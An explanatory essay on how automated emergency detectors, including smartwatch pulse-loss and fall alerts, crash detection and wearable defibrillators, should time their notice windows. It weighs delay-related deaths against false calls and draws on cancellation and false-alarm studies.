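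Limits on the agent's freedom would reduce both problems. Scerri and colleagues found that users of Electric Elves sometimes wanted to overrule its planner, and added constraints that could forbid or require particular actions regardless of what the planner calculated. An emergency agent could have similar constraints, such as a wait of at least 10 seconds and at most 40. It could also keep a set wait for each type of alarm and announce any change in advance. These limits also leave fewer cases to check when testing a policy the agent has learned.

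### Who decides what a false call is worth

The worked example can't be solved until someone decides how many false calls are as bad as one death. LookOut left this kind of judgment to its users, who could set the value of each outcome or choose the thresholds directly. That was reasonable because a calendar that opened at the wrong time annoyed only the person who chose the setting. A false emergency call also burdens the dispatch centre and the crew, and may harm another patient. A wearer who ignored these effects on others would set C too low and get a shorter wait than is best for everyone.

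Manufacturers have reasons to favour one kind of mistake. A company that fears stories about missed emergencies may accept many false calls, while one that fears complaints from dispatch centres may accept more missed emergencies. This preference can have a large effect. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty for an unwanted offer from a quarter of the penalty for failing to help to 1.2 times that penalty, the unwanted share of PRISM's offers fell from 30% to 23%, but PRISM caught only 90% of the moments when help was welcome, down from 100%. A similar change in an emergency device would mean missing one in ten people who needed help.

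Even with an agreed C, some of the results look unfair. Someone who collapses alone is less likely to survive than someone who collapses in front of witnesses, so each second of delay causes fewer expected deaths. All else being equal, the equation sets a longer wait for the person who is alone. Many people would reject that, especially since the device exists largely for people who are alone. A designer could use the same survival figure for everyone or set a maximum wait, but the equation doesn't determine whether they should.

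Supporters reply that choosing a fixed countdown requires the same judgments but leaves them unstated. With a base rate of 0.1% and Hup and colleagues' response figures, extending a window from 20 seconds to 35 makes sense only if one life counts for less than about 2,600 false calls. The limit would be higher if everyday users respond more slowly than the volunteers did. Google chose 35 seconds without publishing any such figure, so doctors, dispatchers and users have no figure to dispute. The designers of an adaptive agent can keep its value for C secret just as easily, but they have to write one down, and a regulator could require them to publish it.

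## How much harm each minute of delay does

A notice window at the start of an emergency postpones everything that follows. If an ambulance would have reached a woman 8 minutes after she collapsed, a 30-second window delays its arrival to 8.5 minutes. The harm from the window is whatever happens to her in that last half-minute. The formula for the best wait depends on this harm, which differs greatly between emergencies.

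### Six per cent a minute, or seven to ten

Survival after a cardiac arrest falls by 7–10% a minute according to Shah and Sunshine, and by 6% according to Hup and colleagues. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because they describe different patients and different stretches of time.

The 6% comes from Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*. They studied 3,723 people in the Netherlands who went into ventricular fibrillation in front of a witness, and timed the interval from the emergency call to the first shock. Each extra minute multiplied the chance of leaving hospital alive by 0.94. This is a relative fall, so a 50% chance becomes 47%, not 44%. Hup and colleagues also mean a relative fall when they write that Google's 35-second window lowers survival by 1.5% to 2.5%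 compared with their own 10 to 20 seconds. Survival of 7.5% would drop to 7.3% or 7.4%.

The Dutch patients had unusually good chances of survival. About half survived, and 84% received cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before the ambulance arrived. Chest compressions keep some blood moving to the brain, so each minute of waiting probably harmed these patients less than it would harm someone who was alone. Stieglis and colleagues excluded unwitnessed arrests because they couldn't tell how long those patients had been unconscious, so the 6% figure doesn't cover the people who most need a watch to call for them.

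CARES, a US cardiac arrest registry, applies the 7–10% figure to each minute without CPR or a shock, and credits it to a statistical model of 1,667 arrests in King County, around Seattle. But that model gives a different number, 5.5 percentage points a minute for someone who receives no treatment. It starts at 67% survival if all treatment begins at the moment of collapse, then subtracts 2.3 points for each minute before CPR, 1.1 for each minute before a shock, and 2.1 for each minute before advanced care. In the model, someone who receives none of these has no chance of survival after about 12 minutes.

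That is an absolute fall, measured from the collapse. The relative fall is about 8% in the first minute and 16% in the seventh, so "7–10% a minute" is at best a rough description of the early minutes. That figure can't mean percentage points for cardiac arrests in general, because three more minutes of delay would then leave no survivors in a group where 20% survive.

Two other studies included patients with any heart rhythm. *Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest* (Majewski, Ball and colleagues, 2024) covers witnessed arrests in Western Australia. *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention* (Goto, Funada and Goto, 2018) uses a Japanese registry.

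| Source | Effect of each extra minute | Minutes counted | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| King County model | 5.5 percentage points less survival without treatment | From collapse | 1,667 with heart disease, in ventricular fibrillation |
| Stieglis and colleagues | 6% lower chance of survival | From emergency call to first shock | 3,723 witnessed, in ventricular fibrillation |
| Majewski and colleagues | 8% lower odds of surviving 30 days | From call to ambulance arrival | 2,130 witnessed, any rhythm |
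| Goto and colleagues | 11% lower odds of surviving a month without serious brain damage | Ambulance response time | 553,426, any rhythm |

The last three studies measure delay after the call, whereas a notice window adds delay before it. The difference probably matters little for someone who is alone, since nobody treats her until help arrives.

The choice between 6% and 10% also matters far less than the patient's chance of survival with prompt treatment. If 7.5% of patients would otherwise survive, a 35-second window causes one extra death in about 380 cardiac arrests at 6% a minute, and one in about 220 at 10%. For untreated patients like those in the King County model, it causes one in 31.

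### Why a faster call would not turn 4% into 20%

In Seattle and King County, 20% of people survive a witnessed cardiac arrest and 4% survive an unwitnessed one. Nationally, 16.1% of people survived in 2025 when a bystander saw the arrest and 4.3% when nobody did, according to CARES (2026). The two groups differ in ways other than the witness's phone call, so the call may not explain the whole gap.

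One difference is the heart's rhythm. A defibrillator can correct some rhythms but can't restart a heart with no electrical activity. The counts in CARES's *Utstein Survival Report* (2026) show that 29% of bystander-witnessed arrests had a shockable rhythm when first checked, compared with 10% of unwitnessed ones. If unwitnessed arrests had the same mix of rhythms as witnessed ones, and survival for each rhythm didn't change, about 7.9% of patients with unwitnessed arrests would survive instead of 4.3%. Rhythm would then account for about 30% of the survival gap. Delay still explains part of that share, because untreated ventricular fibrillation dies away, and with a faster call, help would reach more people while a shock could still work.

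Witnesses can give CPR as well as call for help. According to CARES, bystanders gave CPR in 50.6% of the arrests they saw and in 36.0% of unwitnessed ones. In Western Australia, 17.5% of patients survived for 30 days if a bystander saw the arrest and gave CPR, compared with 5.0% if the bystander saw it but gave none. The ambulance took between nine and ten minutes in both groups.

That 5.0% is sobering for watch designers, because a watch that calls for someone who is alone provides about as much help as a bystander who doesn't give CPR. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CPR, because only 24% of the patients who didn't receive it had a shockable rhythm, compared with 47.5% of those who did.

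*The effect of recognition on survival after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2023), a study of 11,412 arrests in British Columbia, gives a much more optimistic estimate. Recognising the arrest accounted for an estimated 84% of the benefit of having a witness, and stepping in to help accounted for the rest. The study's model predicts that 912 more people would have survived if someone had recognised every unwitnessed arrest but done nothing further for the patient, or 1,198 if bystanders had also responded fully.

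Advancing Health, a Canadian research centre, describes the smaller figure as the effect of someone seeing the cardiac arrest and calling 911. An effect of that size would raise survival among unwitnessed arrests from 2.2% to about 12%, saving about one life for every ten arrests. With a detector that catches two-thirds of pulse losses, as Google's does in tests, it would take about 14 arrests to save one life.

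The Australian and Canadian results conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different patients. Majewski and colleagues included only people whom ambulance crews tried to resuscitate. In the Canadian data, crews did not treat 5,098 of the 11,412 patients, and Shah and Sunshine estimate that about half of people with unwitnessed arrests get no resuscitation because somebody finds them too late. Any call would help those people a great deal. But the Canadian prediction assumes that, once the model has adjusted for what the registry records, people who collapse alone would respond to treatment like those who collapse with others present. If they are older or sicker in ways the registry misses, the predicted 912 is too high.

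Even when a 911 crew was already present as the heart stopped, only 18.1% of patients survived in the 2025 US figures. Many of those patients were already ill enough to need an ambulance, so healthier people might do better, but a faster call alone is unlikely to save most patients.

### When the alternative is hours on the floor

A long lie, meaning a long time spent on the floor after a fall, usually does its damage over hours. It is hard to establish how much of the illness that follows comes from the time on the floor. Fleming and Brayne found that severe cognitive impairment made a long lie much more likely, and people that frail are more likely to die in the following months even if someone helps them up at once. Simply comparing them with people who got up quickly would therefore attribute deaths caused by frailty to the time on the floor.

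A designer can judge a short notice window without knowing exactly how harm grows with delay. Thirty seconds is less than half a percent of the average wait for a category 3 ambulance in England. If harm grows in proportion to time, the window adds less than half a percent to the harm. If harm grows with the square of time, so that later minutes are worse than early ones, the window adds less than 1%. If the person would otherwise have lain there all night, the watch still gets help to them hours sooner.

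This reasoning fails when the fall was caused by something that does harm faster. *Wearable saving lives* (Jansen, Jaspers Focks and colleagues, 2026) describes a 69-year-old man whose heart stopped while he was running alone, hidden from view by a hedge. His Apple Watch detected the fall, called 112 and alerted his family, who reached him and began CPR 6 to 7 minutes after he collapsed. An ambulance arrived about a minute and a half later. The crew gave him four shocks, and he went home after 29 days with a full neurological recovery.

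If the watch followed its usual sequence, it waited about 90 seconds for him to respond or move, which would be between a fifth and a quarter of the time before CPR. He survived, and we can't tell from one case how often others in his position die during the wait. But his case shows why any estimate of the harm from a fall detector's delay has to include the occasional cardiac arrest. If one alert in 100 came from a cardiac arrest with a 7.5% chance of survival, an extra minute's wait would lead to about one more death per 22,000 alerts, using the 6% figure. Strokes and head injuries would add to that.

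### Crashes that nobody else reports

The harm from delay after a crash varies even more from case to case. Someone who is bleeding heavily or can't breathe may die within minutes, while an unhurt driver with a dented car needs only a tow truck. Few of the eCalls that BT connects go to the ambulance service, and most crash alarms probably involve no injury that a half-minute delay would worsen.

The number of lives that automatic calls save depends on how many fatal crashes are reported late and how many of their victims an earlier call would save. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 1,000 road deaths follow crashes that nobody reports for ten minutes, and that an immediate call would save 20 of those 100 people. Automatic calls would then prevent 2% of road deaths. Halving both proportions lowers the figure to 0.5%, and doubling both raises it to 8%.

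Both inputs are hard to observe. Without a witness or a crash recorder, investigators have to estimate when the crash happened, and doctors have to judge whether someone who died would have lived with earlier treatment. The inputs also vary by place. On a busy road, another driver may phone within a minute, so an automatic call helps most on an empty road at night, where hours might otherwise pass before anyone stops.

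In the same example, the iPhone's 40-second wait uses up about 7% of the ten minutes saved. If the benefit rises in proportion to the time saved, the wait loses a little over one of the 20 lives. The call still saves the other 19 or so. A notice window could therefore save more lives than it loses if it leads people to leave crash detection on. An automatic eCall has no notice window, so it avoids this loss.

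### Steep, delayed and flat curves

According to the review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, cells begin to suffer injury within 60 to 90 seconds after the heart stops, but irreversible brain injury accelerates only after about four minutes without blood flow. The heart seems to tolerate a short delay too. In the Dutch study, the first shock stopped the fibrillation in 95% of patients shocked within two minutes of the call, 93% of those shocked after four to five minutes, and 75% of those shocked after more than 16 minutes.

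An early notice window can do harm even if the curve of harm against delay starts flat and then steepens. The median US ambulance took 7.6 minutes to arrive in 2025, so the window further delays treatment that would already come on the steep part. A wait does little harm only if help would still arrive before the steep part begins, for example because a neighbour has a defibrillator.

*Misplaced links in the chain of survival due to an incorrect manual* comes closest to measuring the delay a notice window causes, because it records the time from collapse to call. Among 192 witnessed cardiac arrests in which bystanders gave CPR on their own initiative, nobody survived for a year if the call came six minutes or more after the collapse. There were too few cases to show that survival drops sharply at exactly six minutes. But Google's detector can take 95 seconds from loss of pulse to call, which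 would be about a quarter of those six minutes.

The curve flattens again once few people are left to save. In CARES data, ambulance response time made little difference to survival in unwitnessed arrests, although it mattered a great deal in witnessed ones with a shockable rhythm. In most unwitnessed arrests, an unknown number of minutes has passed before anyone calls, so the patient is already on the flat part of the curve. A watch that detects the arrest within a minute does so while the patient is still on the steep part, where seconds matter, so the CARES result doesn't justify a longer window for people who collapse alone.

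The next table compares the notice window with the whole wait from the emergency to the crew's arrival. The arrival times are the US median for cardiac arrests, New York City's average for its most serious calls, and England's mean for category 3 calls.

| Device and emergency | Before notice | Notice window | Call to arrival | Window's share of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Watch, loss of pulse | Up to 60 s | 35 s | 7 min 36 s | 6% |
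| iPhone, car crash | Almost none | 40 s | 10 min 52 s | 6% |
| Apple Watch, hard fall | Almost none | About 90 s | 1 h 51 min | 1% |

The first two shares are the same, but there is more reason to hurry when a pulse stops, because everyone in real cardiac arrest is getting closer to death, while most people in a detected crash are not. A pulse detector should therefore wait barely longer than a conscious wearer needs to react, and the 10 to 20 seconds that Hup and colleagues recommend fit the evidence better than 35 seconds.

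A phone or car that has the kind of crash data OnStar uses to estimate injuries could call for help at once after a violent collision and wait 40 seconds or more after a minor one.

After a fall, a watch can wait a minute or more before calling for help if the wearer is breathing and has a pulse. A watch with a working pulse sensor could check for a pulse before allowing that long. If it can't find one, it should treat the fall as a possible cardiac arrest and use the shorter wait. But a pulse doesn't rule out a stroke or a serious head injury. People who are able to ask for help can end the countdown early, so those who wait out the full minute are more likely to be unconscious than fallers in general. An estimate of the harm from each minute of delay, averaged over all falls, will therefore be too low for them.

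## What a cancelled or unanswered notice shows

An agent that counts down and then calls for help relies on people who are well to cancel in time and on people who need help not to cancel. Otherwise, it can send ambulances to people who missed the notice because they were asleep or in the shower, or drop a call that somebody needed.

The first assumption is easier to test, because a researcher can set off an alarm on a healthy person's wrist and time the response. Researchers can't stage real emergencies, but wearable defibrillators provide some evidence. They let the patient cancel a shock, and doctors can check the heart recording afterwards to see whether the patient was in danger.

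### How fast people cancel when they expect an alarm

Hup and colleagues gave 26 people a programmable watch to wear from noon to 10 p.m. on one day, and analysed the results for 25 of them, 14 aged 20 to 25 and 11 aged 56 to 64. The watch raised between 10 and 19 alarms per person at times the wearer didn't know in advance. It beeped, vibrated or did both, and the wearer had to tap the screen as quickly as was safe. Before each alarm, the watch waited for ten seconds of stillness, as a real cardiac-arrest detector probably would.

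The median response took 2.88 seconds and varied little by type of alarm: 2.99 seconds for beeps, 2.86 for vibration and 2.76 for both together. But after 10 seconds, a beeping alarm was about six times as likely as a vibrating one to still be active. A designer who compared only typical response times would miss this gap, which matters because slow responses are the ones that turn into false calls.

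### From 511 false alarms a year to two

Hup and colleagues then applied the results for vibrating alarms to the detector with 511 false alarms per user-year. With a 10-second window, wearers would fail to cancel 1.7% of these alarms, resulting in 8.69 false calls a year. With a 20-second window, they would fail to cancel 0.4%, resulting in 2.04. The margins of error on those percentages give a range of about 5 to 15 false calls a year for the 10-second window and 0.5 to 4 for the 20-second window.

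Those margins don't cover the difference between the experiment and ordinary life. The participants knew that alarms were coming and got more than one an hour. They had heard what a false alarm could do to the emergency services, and the two fastest in each age group earned an extra €5. The bonus is probably a smaller problem than the expectation of an alarm. In ordinary life, an ambulance on its way gives people at least as strong a reason to hurry, but only once they have noticed the alert, and people notice faster when they are expecting one. The watch also had no other function, so a buzz always meant an alarm. Google's wearers were slower, clearing 90% of 31 notices within 15 seconds.

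A wearer with 511 false alarms a year would get about ten a week and would soon recognise the alert. But she might also get used to cancelling without thinking, and cancel a real alarm the same way.

Sleep could change the projection far more. Hup and colleagues ran no alarms at night, but the 511 false alarms cover the whole year, including nights. If a third of them happen while the wearer is asleep, and sleepers fail to cancel one in ten of those within 20 seconds, the total rises from 2 false calls a year to about 18. If they miss half, it rises to about 87. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the projection of 2 assumes the wearer is awake for every alarm.

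The evidence on age is also limited. Hup and colleagues found no clear difference in cancellation rates between the younger and older groups, but the sample was so small that one group's rate could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 2.5 times the other's. Nobody in the study was over 64, while the average cardiac arrest patient is 66 to 68 and many people who fall are much older.

### A veto that patients have to keep holding

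The US company ZOLL makes the LifeVest, a defibrillator vest that patients usually wear for a few months. Before giving a shock, it vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders aloud. Reek, Burri and colleagues explain in *The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* that the patient can stop the shock only by holding down two buttons at once, one on either side of the monitor. If the patient lets go, the warnings resume.

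Requiring a person to keep holding the buttons to veto the call is a safeguard, because someone who faints will release them and end the veto. Tapping Cancel on a watch stops the call even if the wearer then passes out.

*High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 456 Swiss patients who wore the LifeVest for an average of two months. The vests raised 10,653 alarms. Only 111, about 1%, came from confirmed ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation, the two rhythms the device is meant to treat. Most of the longer false alarms came from electrical noise, caused for example by poor contact between an electrode and the skin. No patient received an unnecessary shock.

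The veto appeared to stop more than 10,000 false alarms without a single failure, but many of them would have ended without a shock even if the patient had slept through them. In 72% of the alarms, the suspicious signal lasted less than 30 seconds, and the device can give a shock no sooner than 30 seconds after it detects the rhythm.

*False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,019 false alarms among 78 patients in a Berlin hospital's records. Patients ended 61% of them by pressing the device's buttons, and the other 39% stopped by themselves. At most 61% therefore needed a patient to stop them, and probably fewer, since some of the alarms that patients cancelled would have stopped anyway. An agent's designer should count these two groups separately, because a short delay is enough for false alarms that soon stop by themselves, while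 persistent ones need someone to respond.

The Berlin patients received no unnecessary shocks either, but some patients in larger studies did. *Aggregate National Experience with the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator* (Chung, Szymkiewicz and colleagues, 2010) describes the first large US registry, in which 67 of 3,569 patients received an unnecessary shock between 2002 and 2006. At the same monthly rate, the Swiss patients would have received about 13. *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* (Israel, Staudacher and colleagues, 2022) reports that in VEST, a randomised trial of the LifeVest, 4.5% of patients used the buttons to avoid an unnecessary shock and 0.6% received one. Roughly seven in eight of the patients who faced an unnecessary shock therefore stopped it, although these figures count patients and not alarms.

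Watch wearers may do worse than any of these patients. A LifeVest patient gets training that may last an hour or more, feels the vibration against the body and has a painful shock to avoid. Doctors can also decide against the device for someone who couldn't manage it. Reek and colleagues report that about 5% of prescribed patients turn out to be unsuitable, and Israel and colleagues estimate that 10–15% of potential users can't operate it correctly. Nobody checks whether a person buying a smartwatch can cancel an alert.

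### Vetoes by people in real danger

The same Swiss records show that people often cancel when the alarm is real. Of the 111 true episodes, 17 ended in a shock and 5 stopped within 30 seconds. In the other 89, the dangerous rhythm continued and the patient held off the shock.

This was often reasonable. Ventricular tachycardia can leave a person awake, and a shock is then painful and frightening. But the tachycardia can also turn into cardiac arrest, and a patient who has it needs a doctor even if a shock can wait. After patients stopped using the LifeVest, 86% of those with a recorded episode received an implanted defibrillator, compared with 46% of the others.

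Other registries had similar results. In a US registry cited in *Multiparameter Monitoring with a Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator*, patients held off treatment in 90 of 120 episodes of sustained ventricular tachycardia. In a European registry described in *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, patients held off shocks in 24 such episodes and received them in 13. The 90 episodes in the US registry came from only 22 patients, so the share of episodes in which treatment was held off is a poor guide to how likely any one patient is to cancel.

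In one case from Chung and colleagues, a man with sustained ventricular tachycardia held the buttons to veto a shock for ten minutes before he let the device deliver it. The shock failed, and so did four more in the ambulance and the emergency department. Drugs eventually restored a normal rhythm. He lost little by refusing the shock, but he needed hospital treatment for the whole ten minutes.

ZOLL's *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management*, a sheet for ambulance crews, accurately calls the buttons a consciousness test. Pressing them shows that the patient is awake, which is most of the information a defibrillator needs. An agent deciding whether to call an ambulance needs more, because someone having a stroke or a heart attack may be wide awake.

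Some of the 89 vetoes might not have happened if the buttons had stopped an ambulance call instead of a painful shock. Even so, an agent doesn't have to rely on one button for both questions. After a cancellation, it could offer to ring a relative or a doctor. If its sensors still show a dangerous rhythm, it could say so before accepting the veto, because the user may assume it's another false alarm.

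A cancellation can also go out of date quickly. *Heart Rate Threshold Settings for Ventricular Tachycardia in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators* (Ringquist, Bianco and Tung, 2026) covers 676 US patients who received a necessary shock for ventricular tachycardia. Of these, 175 (26%) had first used the buttons that hold off a shock. Their episodes typically lasted about 50 seconds longer than those of patients who hadn't (83 seconds compared with 33 for the faster form of tachycardia, and 117 compared with 67 for the slower form).

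All of these patients eventually got their shock because the LifeVest kept monitoring them and their cancellation was only temporary. A watch that stopped checking after one tap would have left them without help. It should keep checking after a cancellation and give a new notice if the danger signs continue. The drawback is that a wearer with a faulty sensor would have to cancel the same false alarm several times. The Berlin patients already did this, pressing the button an average of 1.9 times for each false alarm they ended.

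### When the wrong person cancels

A watch usually can't tell who pressed Cancel. Someone who finds the wearer on the floor may press it just to stop the noise, or because they think they are helping. This does no harm if they have already called an ambulance, but if they believe the wearer is only drunk or asleep, it may stop the only call anyone would have made.

Chung and colleagues describe a defibrillator patient whose heart went back into a dangerous rhythm minutes after a successful shock. The patient's spouse prevented a second shock, and the patient died. It was one death among 3,569 patients, and Reek and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no deaths from improper use of the device had been reported in recent years. ZOLL nevertheless tells relatives, in *Information for Family and Caregivers*, that only the patient should press the buttons, because anyone else who does so may block a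 treatment that the patient needs to survive.

The company has also patented ways to check who is pressing the button. In ZOLL's *Medical device configured to test for user responsiveness*, the button sends a weak electrical signal into the body of whoever touches it. If the electrodes on the patient's chest pick up the signal, the patient is pressing the button. If they don't, the device can ignore the press and tell the bystander to move away. Another version compares the heartbeat in the finger on the button with the one in the patient's chest. The patent also suggests a ring or bracelet that identifies the patient, or a code or password.

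These checks would stop a stranger from vetoing the call, but most wouldn't stop a confused patient from doing so. Someone with a head injury may tap the nearest button without understanding the question. A code tests for confusion better because the user has to remember it, but some people who are well would forget it too.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 alarms are real and that 10 of those 100 people would cancel by mistake. Suppose also that requiring a code to cancel prevents five of these mistakes, but 1% of the people with false alarms then fail to cancel. The code would add about 99 false calls, or about 20 for each needed call it saves. If only 10 of the 10,000 alarms were real and the other rates stayed the same, it would add about 200 false calls for each needed call saved. A code may therefore make sense for a patient at high risk but be a poor choice for an ordinary watch.

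People can silence an alarm without judging whether it is right, either because they are confused or because they want the noise to stop. Weipert's *Ineffective Shocks of a Wearable Defibrillator* describes a patient whose device repeated an alarm for 14 hours. The patient disconnected the battery several times. One minute after the last alarm, the patient's heart went back into ventricular fibrillation. The device detected it correctly but delivered five shocks of only 4 to 6 joules instead of the programmed 150, and the patient died. The battery disconnections didn't necessarily cause the death, and after hours of alarms they may only have meant that the patient wanted quiet.

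Coercion is a different problem, because the right person presses the cancel button and understands what it does. An attacker could force a user to cancel a call, or an abusive partner could stand over her while she does it. Checking her fingerprint or heartbeat would only confirm that she had pressed the button herself.

A phone or an AI assistant could guard against coerced cancellations with a duress code, as burglar alarms do. One code would cancel the call, and a second would show the same screen while the agent silently called for help. However, a frightened user would have to remember a code she had probably never used. If she entered it by mistake, police would arrive without warning, expecting violence. The defibrillator registries didn't track coerced vetoes, so they can't show how often such a code would be needed. A duress code makes most sense as an option for people who know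 they are at risk from someone close to them.

### Why people who are well don't answer

An unanswered notice is as hard to interpret as a cancelled one. LifeVest patients who received an unnecessary shock had often failed to use the buttons, and ZOLL recorded the reasons they gave. Chung and colleagues report one reason for each episode.

| Reason for not using the buttons | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
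| Inconsistent or unconcerned | 32.4% |
| Asleep | 26.5% |
| Physically or mentally unable to respond | 11.8% |
| Didn't remember why | 10.3% |
| Didn't remember the training | 10.3% |
| A mental or physical obstacle at the time | 4.4% |
| Didn't hear the alarm | 4.4% |

These people were about to get a painful shock and didn't stop it, although their hearts weren't in the rhythm the device is meant to treat. The largest group had no recorded physical difficulty. They didn't use the buttons reliably or weren't worried. A longer countdown would do little for them, and it wouldn't help the people who had forgotten their training.

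Sleep accounts for about a quarter of the failures, slightly less than the share of the day most people spend asleep. The siren and vibration may wake people well, or patients may set off fewer false alarms at night because they move less. The registry can't separate the two explanations.

Many people with diabetes wear glucose monitors day and night. According to *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*, night alarms may disturb a partner more than the wearer, who often sleeps on. A partner who wakes can help an emergency agent by checking on the wearer. But a tired partner who has heard many false alarms may cancel the alert without checking, and the agent would record the cancellation as the wearer's own answer.

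People sometimes ignore their watches even when they are awake. Some researchers collect data by making a smartwatch vibrate and show a single quick question many times a day. In a pilot study of this method, *Measuring Criterion Validity of Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (Micro-EMA)*, 17 users answered 82% of the questions that reached them, in an average of 5.5 seconds. *Feasibility and usability of microinteraction ecological momentary assessment using a smartwatch* cites earlier studies with response rates between 76% and 92%. Across these studies, people who were fine, as far as anyone knew, left between 8% and 24% of the questions unanswered.

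An emergency alert should get a response more often than a research question, since it is louder and the user has more to lose by ignoring it. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat silence as near proof of an emergency. If 1% of alarms were real and people ignored a fifth of the false ones, silence would raise the chance of an emergency to at most about 5%.

Alerts also fail because the user doesn't notice them. A phone in a coat pocket across the room can vibrate without anyone feeling it. Someone with hearing loss may miss a siren that would wake the neighbours, and anyone may miss one on a loud street. The Hup experiment suggests making the alert vibrate on the wrist, which should also suit many people who can't hear well. When the agent is a home alarm or a car, the designer could add a flashing light or send the alert to the user's watch as well. Some robotaxi passengers sleep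 through calls from remote staff, so even a human voice may not be enough.

People who are conscious can also stay silent in a real emergency. Among Ringquist and colleagues' 676 patients, 501 didn't use the buttons, and 317 of the whole group lost consciousness. Even if all 317 were among the 501, 184 patients neither pressed the buttons nor passed out, as far as the records show. They may have been in pain or have decided to accept the shock. An agent that took any sign of wakefulness as a reason not to call would have failed people like them, and rules that drop an alert as soon as the wearer moves have the same weakness.

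### People who don't want to be resuscitated

Sometimes a person who doesn't answer a notice is unconscious and badly needs help, but would have refused it. Van den Beuken, van Schuppen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Users’ Attitudes Toward Automated Smartwatch Cardiac Arrest Detection*, surveyed 1,005 smartwatch owners and 1,344 patients at increased risk of cardiac arrest in the Netherlands. About three-quarters of each group said they would use a watch that detected a cardiac arrest and automatically alerted the emergency services.

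The others were unwilling or unsure, and the reason that both smartwatch owners and patients gave most often was that they didn't want to be resuscitated. Cultural or religious objections came second among the smartwatch owners, whose average age was 49. Of the 290 patients who gave reasons, 92 said they didn't want to use a smartwatch.

Van den Beuken and colleagues suspect that some people refuse because they are too pessimistic about the outcome, and they point out that 90–95% of Dutch survivors have a good neurological result. That figure may change some minds, but it covers only survivors, and across Europe only about 7.5% of people survive after a resuscitation attempt. Someone who knows both numbers could still reasonably refuse. The survey is also limited because 30 respondents seemed to confuse cardiac arrest with a heart attack, and both groups were better educated than the Dutch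 population.

An agent can't learn during the notice window that a user refuses resuscitation, because the user is unconscious. Leaving the pulse detector off doesn't rule out resuscitation, because a fall alert can also lead to it, as it did for the runner whose heart stopped behind a hedge. A user who doesn't want to be resuscitated could turn off every automatic call, but she might still want an ambulance for a broken hip. She needs a way to record her refusal at set-up, and the agent needs to pass it on with the call. Whether an ambulance crew may act on it would depend on local law, and if they can't confirm it, they may start chest compressions anyway.

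## What false calls cost and who bears the cost

When a user sleeps through a notice or can't feel it, a false alarm becomes a false call, and a dispatcher has to handle it. The number of these calls depends first on how often detectors are wrong in daily life, which is far more often than laboratory results suggest.

### Fall detectors on real falls

Researchers usually test fall detectors on volunteers who fall on purpose, because real falls are hard to record. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) estimates that recording 100 real falls would take about 300 person-years of wearing a sensor. The study had 29 usable recordings from a motion sensor on the lower back, nearly all from people with a rare brain disease that causes frequent falls.

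They ran 13 published algorithms on these recordings. On average, the algorithms caught 57% of the falls. On full-day recordings from three patients, they gave between 3 and 85 false alarms a day. The algorithm that best balanced detection against false alarms had caught every simulated fall in its designers' tests, with 0.6 false alarms a day. With real patients, it caught 83% of the falls and gave about five false alarms a day.

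Longer trials have had somewhat better results. *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* (2015) covers 16 older people and 15,500 hours of data. The sensor caught 12 of 15 falls and gave one false alarm every 40 hours, a rate the researchers had halved by adjusting their analysis. At that rate, there were about 390 false alarms and 12 detected falls, so about 3% of the alarms were real.

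Chaudhuri (2015), in *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Fall Detection Device*, gave 18 people with an average age of 86 a detector to wear on a clip or neck cord for up to four months. When it sensed a fall, it called a reception desk. The detectors raised 84 alarms, 83 of them false, or about one false alarm every 13 days. Thirty-five came during ordinary activities such as sitting or walking, and another 23 when someone dropped the device or put it down.

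Most of these wearers forgot how to cancel an alarm, and one complained that the desk answered too quickly. In the experiment by Hup and colleagues, by contrast, people cancelled nearly every vibrating alert within 10 seconds, but they were all 64 or younger and could cancel with one tap.

The only real alarm in Chaudhuri's trial came when a woman fell backwards at a theatre and hit her head. The device placed the call, but she was unconscious and couldn't speak to the person who answered. The device missed the three other falls that participants had while wearing it. They had eight more while not wearing it, four of them while it was charging.

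Making a fall detector more sensitive catches more falls but can produce an overwhelming number of false alarms. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, tested five models on 20-minute recordings of real falls, drawn from a collection of 145 falls by 41 people. The best model caught 75% of the falls with about one false alarm every three hours. A more sensitive setting caught 94%, but with more than three false alarms an hour.

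Suppose someone wears this detector for 16 hours a day and falls once a year. The sensitive setting would add nearly 18,000 false alarms a year and raise the chance of catching the fall by 19 percentage points. That is about 93,000 extra false alarms for each extra fall caught. Even if the wearer cancelled 99.6% of each year's extra alarms, about 70 more false calls would still go out. The recordings cover only the minutes around a fall, so the rate over a whole day may be lower, but it would have to be far lower for this setting to be usable.

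### Why laboratory accuracy doesn't carry over

Designers set their thresholds to match falls by volunteers, who know they are about to fall and land on mats. In 9 of the 32 falls that Bagalà and colleagues recorded, the person hit a wall, a bed or other furniture before or instead of the floor, which can soften the impact. Algorithms that check whether the person is lying down after a fall can also miss someone who ends up on their knees or slumped against a table.

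*A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* describes a phone app that missed 10 of 37 real falls. In six of them, the phone didn't register a hard enough impact, and in at least one of these the user wasn't carrying it. In three others, the user went down on one knee. Someone who drops to one knee may not need an ambulance, so not every missed fall is an emergency. But each check a designer adds to avoid false alarms gives the detector another way to miss a fall.

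Laboratory tests also include too few everyday movements. Volunteers perform a short list of movements, while people at home drop into armchairs, wave their arms and bump into dinner tables. Sitting down causes a moment of partial weightlessness, which a simple algorithm can misclassify as the start of a fall.

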